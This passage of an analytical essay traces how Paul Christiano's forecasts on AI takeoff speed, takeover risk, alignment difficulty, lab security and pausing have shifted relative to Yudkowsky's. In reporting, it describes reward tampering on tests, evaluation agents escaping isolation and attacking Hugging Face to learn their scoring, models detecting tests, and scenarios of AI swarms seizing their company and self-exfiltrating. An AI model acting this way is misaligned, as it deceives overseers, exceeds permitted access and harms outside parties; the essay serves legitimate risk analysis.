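But he still rejected the idea of a critical threshold at which AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expected AI systems to do research much as humans do and to get gradually better at it. He found Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than the claims about speed, which he called "already probably quantitatively wrong". He had always been closer to Yudkowsky on speed than on thresholds, so a comparison of his views over the years needs to treat the two separately.

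### The September 2026 argument

In September Christiano wrote that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He believed this would produce superintelligence. Progress that fast would be at least 18 times the average pace of the past nine years.

In a simple model of what this would take, a company has automated all its AI research and has a fixed number of chips. Its software efficiency is how much useful work it gets from those chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, which in the simplest version of the model doubles the speed of research.

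But good ideas get harder to find. The number r measures how quickly this happens, and is defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 78% more work than the one before it, but the researchers are by then working twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 169% more work and about 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it, so doublings speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1.

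To connect this to Christiano's forecast, suppose software efficiency has doubled every six months since 2017, or about 18 times. The next table shows how hard it would be to fit another 18 doublings into six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 18 doublings if the first takes a month | First doubling needed to fit 18 into six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 50 years | 7 hours |
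| 1.0 | Same length | 18 months | 10 days |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 8 months | 23 days |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 3.4 months | 54 days |

If r is 0.7, no realistic start would be fast enough for the forecast to come true. If r is 1.2, research would have to begin at about eight times its assumed historical pace as soon as it was fully automated. That is a large increase, but an AI company could run a huge number of AI researchers around the clock. Christiano's forecast therefore depends on both a fast start and strong feedback, though the start can be slower if the feedback is stronger.

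He did not give a value for r. Lifland and colleagues include a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year, but only if better software can produce an explosion by itself. Most of the disagreement is about whether it can. The model also can't hold indefinitely, because with r fixed at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, efficiency would become infinite after about nine months. r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits.

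The model has a threshold at r = 1, much like the one in Yudkowsky's reactor, but growth rates on either side of it diverge slowly. After ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times as efficient, the next doubling takes 28% less time than the first if r is 1.05, and 44% more if r is 0.95. A reactor runs away quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a round of AI research can take days or weeks. So the threshold alone isn't enough for an explosion that starts within an hour, as Yudkowsky suggests. That would also require much faster rounds of research or a sudden jump in r.

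### Experiments and chips

The most serious problem with this model is its assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. Researchers also need to run experiments, which take chips. If a company gets far more automated researchers but no more chips, many of the researchers will spend their time waiting for results.

Even a mild shortage can have a large effect. If r is still 1.2, but doubling software efficiency makes research only 62% faster instead of 100% faster, each doubling takes about 10% longer than the last because it still requires 78% more work. If the first takes a month, 18 doublings take about 44 months instead of eight. The company still makes very rapid progress, but its doublings slow down from the start, so there is no explosion.

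Better software can also relieve the shortage. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality. Better researchers may also choose more informative experiments. But some methods show their value only in the largest models, and if companies keep making those larger, running more small experiments wouldn't help much.

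Christiano thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome this shortage, but Erdil doubts it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a position similar to Erdil's. It accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs but denies that self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff.

The shortage also affects how to interpret the recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times, and they stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. For example, if doubling research labour raised the pace by only 41%, the company would need nearly three times as much labour to go 1.7 times as fast. On that assumption, AI is already doing a great deal at Anthropic. But the same bottleneck means that each further speed-up would take a disproportionate amount of extra labour,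 which makes an explosion harder to reach.

### Applying the 2018 test to 2027

If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and world output doubles during 2028, a slow takeoff would also require output to double between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. With growth of about 3% in each of the first three years, output would have to grow by 83% in 2027 alone, which is close to the doubling assumed for 2028.

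Even if output first doubles within a year in 2030, growth would have to average about 25% a year from January 2027 until then for the takeoff to count as slow. Almost any explosive growth before the end of the decade would therefore count as fast.

Superintelligence could arrive quickly in a slow takeoff if the economy took years to respond. Suppose the time needed to build factories and power lines limited growth to 10%, 20%, 35% and 60% in the four years after 2027. Output would nearly triple over those years without doubling in any one of them, so the takeoff would count as slow. But Christiano's 2023 remarks about Dyson spheres suggest that he doesn't expect such a long delay.

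Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff has very likely risen above his earlier figure of about a third. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence covers only the first year of development without a slowdown, and most such cases would be fast by his test. The total would also include the chance that superintelligence arrives a year or two later. Governments and companies may slow development enough to bring the total back down, but they would have to prevent a large share of these cases.

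However, shorter timelines could produce this rise without any change in his view of how AI improves, because his test measures the run-up in calendar years. The economy would have plenty of time to complete a four-year doubling before AI that arrives in 2045, but not before AI that arrives in 2027, even if both develop through exactly the same steps.

### Has he moved towards Yudkowsky?

A critic could say that this is too generous to Christiano. *Takeoff Speeds* defined a slow takeoff by the economic boom, which was supposed to follow from his central argument because slightly weaker systems should already have been transforming the world. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that a year of 10% world growth before disaster was "very likely". By November 2026 he thought superintelligence might be a year away, and world growth was far below 10%.

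On the November podcast, according to Patel's summary, Christiano explained how an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for humans to compete with or control. Such a system wouldn't first have to spread through the economy. Yudkowsky had predicted something much closer to this. He expected the economy to continue more or less as usual while a dangerous system developed inside a laboratory, with prototypes far ahead of anything on sale.

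Christiano had also said in advance what would count against his view. In 2021 he said that if Dyson-sphere technology arrived in 2025, his forecast would have been wrong because important assumptions behind it would have failed. If the technology arrived two or three years later than that, those assumptions would still not obviously hold. He has since lost the Olympiad bet, and he had said that losing it would be some evidence against a gradual takeoff. In the November passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he said there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth.

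If a fast takeoff happens, Yudkowsky should get a fair amount of credit. He was nearly certain that no four-year doubling would come first, while Christiano gave such a takeoff about a 30% chance. An observer who had trusted them equally should then favour Yudkowsky by roughly three to one.

Christiano also has a good defence. His central claim was that AI would get better at research in visible steps, and it has. In 2021 he predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, which would greatly speed up coding before the end. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies. Anthropic also looks close to his milestone of doubling the pace of research. Lifland and colleagues ran their model with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May, and the figure for November is 1.7. If both figures are right, AI's contribution grew quickly but not suddenly.

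The September argument uses the same mechanism. In 2021 he described research speeding up, with each doubling of its pace taking less time than the last, and in 2026 he asked whether the feedback is strong enough for that to happen. He expects the explosion to come from large companies automating the research they already do, which is where he told Yudkowsky to look. His statement doesn't rely on a missing ingredient or on one strange prototype.

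A continuous takeoff can also be terrifying. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away but nobody would want to ski down. The article describes an earlier model of Davidson's in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by value, to being able to do all of them. Systems far better than humans follow within another year.

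AI companies' revenue gives Christiano some further support. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff had no idea how much AI would earn per year before takeoff, and gave equal probability to each order of magnitude from $10 million to $10 trillion. Because $100 billion is two-thirds of the way along that scale, they would have seen only a one-in-three chance of revenue getting that high before takeoff. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July 2026 without a takeoff. If Christiano's view made this nearly certain, the odds should move by a factor of three in his favour.

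But Yudkowsky could reject this description of his view, since he said in 2021 that AI companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar industry before the world ended. The revenue is therefore evidence against people who expected AI to earn almost nothing until the last moment, but much weaker evidence against him.

Christiano has probably moved towards Yudkowsky on how much warning the economy will give, but it isn't clear that he has changed his view of how AI improves. His 2018 argument seems to have failed mainly in assuming that AI good enough to transform research would already have transformed much of the economy. It now looks quite possible that AI companies will automate their own research first, because they can use a new model the day they finish training it, while a hospital or a construction firm may take years to adopt it.

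Yudkowsky no longer treats speed as essential. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but says their argument doesn't need it. They assume only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Christiano could therefore come to agree completely with Yudkowsky about speed and still think humanity has a much better chance of keeping control than Yudkowsky does.

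### Evidence that could separate the two views

World economic growth is the clearest test, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both discussed it in advance. In 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that 10% growth caused by widespread AI would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. If AI is about to become superintelligent and growth is still 3%, the economic part of Christiano's view was wrong. Growth could still rise after an intelligence explosion, but too late to be the warning Christiano expected.

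We could learn more about the mechanism by measuring research speed. If AI multiplies the pace of research at Anthropic by 1.7 now, 2.5 a few months later and 4 after that, and other companies follow slightly behind, Christiano would have been right to expect intermediate steps, even if they all came within a year. A single new model that raised the figure from 2 to 20 would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view, especially if it relied on a technique that most of the industry had ignored.

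The companies currently report different results. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in October, but if it doubles its pace in the next few months, Anthropic was probably just early. If it doesn't, Anthropic may have found something its competitors lack, which would fit poorly with Christiano's view that large, well-funded rivals should stay fairly close together.

Most of this evidence stays inside the companies, as it did with METR's report. A company's staff might watch the pace of research double four times in a year while outsiders saw only two product releases and one frightening announcement. Christiano could then be right that the takeoff was gradual, yet hardly anyone would have had the warning he once expected it to bring.

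## Alignment, security and slowing down in his old and new estimates

Christiano's accounts of how people would lose control of superintelligence, and of what might prevent it, suggest that he has grown more worried about how well companies and governments will respond, and that his view of the underlying problem has changed less. These accounts are better evidence than his percentages, which can't show whether he now thinks people are more likely to lose control of superintelligence once it exists.

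### How takeover happens

In a March 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, Christiano described two ways people could lose control. Both take place in a world that already relies on AI for most things. He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

In the first, AI gets very good at reaching goals that people can measure, at the expense of goals they can't. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because suppressing complaints also reduces reports. People would fix such problems for a while, until the fixes became too complicated for anyone to design without AI. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

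In the second, training produces AI systems that seek influence. They would perform well in training because good work is an effective way to gain influence, and they would behave well for as long as people could replace them. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, many automated systems would fail together, and the influence-seeking ones would have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperating. Or there might be no visible catastrophe, and military leaders would one day find that their orders had no effect.

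In Häggström's summary of the podcast, the 2026 scenario starts when a swarm of AI agents gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano thought all this could plausibly happen within 6–12 months.

This looks a lot like the picture he rejected in 2019. But he also wrote that year that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would "start to look more like the caricature", because the same problems would arise inside an AI lab before the rest of the world had adopted the technology. So the new scenario is roughly what his 2019 view implies if takeoff is fast, and it doesn't require any new belief about why AI systems would turn against people.

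A fast takeover does require more of the AI, which has to take power that nobody has given it. In the slow stories, and in the version Christiano gave Filan in 2021 with 100 billion AI workers, people voluntarily hand over the economy and much of the military.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that it could. He agrees that agents escaping their restrictions and hacking companies are a serious concern, but thinks that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He would rather they worked on poorly controlled AI in military settings, which is already dangerous and easier to explain to national security officials. He wrote before the Toronto lectures, in response to similar scenarios by other people, including the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She suggested that governments and militaries may fully depend on a company's AI by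 the time a rogue swarm controls the company. That would make seizing military power much easier, but armies don't usually adopt new technology within a year, so her scenario fits Christiano's three-year window better than his 6–12 months.

Christiano's November figures imply at least about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives within a year. If the AI could take over only by controlling the company, copying itself out, spreading, and overpowering the government, each of those four steps would need about a 74% chance of success given the ones before it. That seems high for the last step. But a superintelligence would presumably have other routes, and Christiano wrote in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely". Steckler's doubts should therefore lower the estimate, but by less than if it depended on this route alone.

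### Reward as a motive

In his September statement, Christiano gave a simpler reason AI agents might want power. Companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An agent asked to write a program might get a high score by writing a good one or by tampering with the tests. If the grader misses the tampering, training reinforces it.

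An agent that has learned to pursue reward in general then has reasons to find out how the grader works, hide what it is doing and stop people from interfering. In the extreme case, its most reliable way to keep getting a high score is to control the computers and the people who run them.

In 2019 he described systems that sought influence and performed well in order to get it, whereas in 2026 he described systems that seek reward and might need power to secure it. He assumes less in the newer account, because companies train for reward on purpose, while the older one required training to produce influence-seeking by accident. In 2019 he said he didn't know how often that would happen, but he found it "very plausible" that it would happen by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would happen almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent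 it.

By September 2026 he thought public evidence from recent incidents had shown that the danger from reward was more than theoretical. He didn't name the incidents in his statement, but according to Gibbs he discussed the Hugging Face hack in his first Toronto lecture. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

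This fits his account of reward unusually well. The agents got round a restriction, worked together and attacked an outside company, apparently to find out how they were being graded. However, OpenAI was testing their hacking ability at the time, so the attack is less surprising than it would have been during an unrelated task such as accounting. Trying to find out how a test is scored is also very different from trying to take over the world.

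The incident meets only part of the test Christiano set in 2019. That test required an AI to behave well in order to betray people later, despite a modest effort to prevent it. OpenAI had tried and failed to isolate the agents, but METR's explanation is that they were seeking information about their score, not that they had been waiting to betray people.

The incident is also the kind of warning he feared the world might not get. In *What failure looks like*, he worried that if people were good at catching small failures, they might see no medium-sized ones before the catastrophe, and so never agree to take expensive precautions.

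### How hard he thinks alignment is

According to Patel's summary of the November podcast, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward tampering to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This sounds much gloomier than his 2023 estimate of a 15% chance of takeover.

The two estimates may be consistent, because the 15% took every effort into account, while the newer statement is about one approach at a time. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and they succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. If they all depended on the same assumption, the chance would be only 40%. His statement fits either case. In 2019, when he put the loss from misalignment at 10%, he was sure of no more than a one-in-three chance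 that researchers would find a complete solution on paper, which is also below even odds.

The rest of his 2019 case for optimism has weakened. At the time, he saw a one-in-three chance that no serious problem existed, and he can hardly give that much weight to it now. He also thought researchers might solve the problem after ten years of work, and they may now have one year left. Removing both chances from the 2019 calculation, and changing nothing else, raises his estimate from 10% to about 22%. He never did this calculation, but it shows that his estimate could double without him thinking alignment is any harder than he used to.

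The main hope is now that AI systems will solve alignment during the intelligence explosion. By Häggström's account, Christiano thinks things will probably end badly unless these systems come up with something clever that nobody has thought of yet.

He had defended a version of this plan in 2019, when he suggested that a friendly animal slightly smarter than humans could help breed the next one. But he had also recognized a problem with it in *What failure looks like*, where he wrote that people would have to automate their safeguards against influence-seeking AI, and that the automated safeguards would then face the same pressure to seek influence.

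Two of his recent remarks make that problem look closer. According to Scott, Christiano predicted in October that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so people would rely on AI to review other AI, even though AI can obscure what it is doing. In Toronto, according to Gibbs, he said that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Under the plan, people would therefore have to trust alignment research by systems they can't reliably check. In an intelligence explosion, they might have weeks to study each generation before relying on it to build the next, instead of the years they might have had in 2019.

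### Why weak security makes takeover more likely

A company's ability to slow down depends on its lead. If it is nine months ahead and sees signs that its newest system is dangerous, it can spend several of those months on safety and still be ahead. But if a rival has stolen the system and the company stops, the rival will continue the work, perhaps with fewer precautions.

A thief could take the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and have a working copy. A thief who took the research methods instead would need a lot of chips to train a new model, but the methods would also help with every later model. Methods are harder to protect, because employees discuss them in messages, store them in shared code and remember them when they change jobs.

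Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached the messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Patel mentioned researchers who had used Anthropic's model Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. A government intelligence service would presumably do better.

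In October 2023, Christiano praised Anthropic for publishing a security goal. The goal was that, for models above a certain level of danger, criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights and even states couldn't steal them without significant expense. It covered weights but not messages or code, so the intrusions he described in 2026 don't show that Anthropic missed it. They suggest that the goal left out something important, since a rival with enough chips may need only the methods.

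In Toronto he said that one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome is for the US to conclude that continuing AI development is unsafe after important AI technology has reached an adversary. Policymakers would then have to choose between continuing development they consider dangerous and letting the adversary go ahead without them.

He therefore told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms for pretraining and reinforcement learning until they can prevent theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said. He thought fixing security would take months at least, possibly 6–12.

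He also sees a severe risk of takeover in that same period. If companies work on security while continuing research at full speed, he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year, so better security could easily come too late.

Whether a pause would use up a developer's lead depends on how easily rivals can steal its work. If they can copy everything, each improvement helps them as much as it helps the developer, so the developer loses almost no ground to them by stopping. If theft is difficult and they rely mostly on their own research, they will catch up during the pause. Christiano is confident that security is poor, but the case for stopping also requires that rivals are exploiting this, or soon will.

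He admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but didn't say what anyone there thought of the idea.

### Pausing in 2023 and 2026

Christiano explained his earlier position on pausing in an October 2023 post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. A responsible scaling policy is a company's published commitment to pause if its models become dangerous before it has adequate protections. Christiano had helped develop these policies and was promoting them.

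He wrote that pausing immediately would be the safest action in an ideal world. But he thought the risk was still low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to danger. If protections didn't improve, he thought a pause would eventually be necessary.

By November 2026 he thought developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have what they need to slow down later. He told the Toronto audience that "our brakes are not good enough" and gave "not training GPT-7" as an example of slowing down. This goes further than his request on the podcast, because a company could stop improving its algorithms and still train a bigger model with the old ones.

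Christiano applied nearly the same rule in 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he accepted continued development if the risk was low and the plan was good, and in 2026 he thought neither was true. Someone who followed the 2023 post and believed his current estimates would also want to stop development.

Christiano became more pessimistic about warning signs. In 2023 he thought there would probably be stronger evidence of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe, and he told a reader that almost all the risk came from people failing to manage dangers they had already noticed. In November 2026 he said that risk assessment was probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. If models can recognise tests, a policy that relies on tests to trigger a pause is less useful than it looked in 2023.

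His view of acting alone may have changed too. In 2023 he called the effects of a pause on large training runs in the West ambiguous, because chips would keep piling up and allow faster catch-up later, and development might move to countries with looser rules. Both concerns still apply to a pause on algorithms. He seems to think theft outweighs them, and a pause of 6–12 months leaves less time for chips to pile up than an indefinite one. In both years he thought companies couldn't reduce the risk enough on their own and governments would have to coordinate internationally.

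How much a pause helps depends on how hard alignment is. In 2023 Christiano estimated that very good policies could cut the risk by perhaps a factor of ten. One reader found this wild and thought that even a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, since a few years' delay wouldn't be enough if alignment was very hard. Christiano answered that he was assuming international regulation, and that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult.

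That is a fair defence of the tenfold figure, but it doesn't apply to the pause he wants now. Fixing security in 6–12 months would make a longer slowdown possible, but it wouldn't do much about alignment unless companies and governments then used that opportunity.

### How the expected response enters his numbers

In September 2026, Christiano's all-things-considered estimate of the risk of AI takeover within three years was 15%. That is 30% of the 50% he gave in November, as if he expected people's efforts to remove 70% of the risk. His 2023 estimates with and without such efforts had the same ratio.

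The match is partly coincidence, because he may have raised his overall estimate by November. If it had reached 32%, efforts would remove only 36% of the risk.

A slowdown lowers the overall estimate only if it happens and works, and security affects whether it works. In an invented example, there is a 90% chance that developers try to slow down. The risk is 50% if they don't try or if theft defeats the attempt, and 5% if the slowdown works.

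| Chance that theft defeats a slowdown | Overall risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 40% | 26% |

The AI is the same in both rows, and developers are equally willing to slow down. Christiano could therefore have become considerably more worried in November just by learning how easily outsiders had got into OpenAI and Anthropic.

He would also have to raise his overall estimate if people took it as a sign that no reaction was needed.

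### The objection about his board seat

Wilkins argued that Christiano's actions undermine his warning. He asked why researchers like Christiano don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls" if they truly believe their company's products could wipe out humanity.

Christiano had answered most of this in September, when he wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He believed that leading developers could do a lot to improve things without waiting for anyone else, by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common safety standards. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that he arrived after a series of incidents in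 which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing.

Thinking that a company is dangerous is consistent with agreeing to help supervise it. Someone who expected OpenAI to carry on with or without him would have good reason to accept the role. Since joining, Christiano has also publicly asked the company to stop part of its research, which would be surprising if he had given up his views to get the role.

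A better objection than the one Wilkins made is that Christiano's presence may reassure the public and regulators without changing what OpenAI does. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board, so he may have less influence than his reputation suggests. In 2023, a reader raised a similar worry about responsible scaling policies, fearing the public would take the name to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as possible. Christiano agreed that the name would be bad if it gave a false sense of security.

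In his September statement, he says that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This standard is sensible, but outsiders would find it hard to apply to his main request, because they can see whether OpenAI releases a new model but not whether its researchers have stopped improving the algorithms behind the next one.
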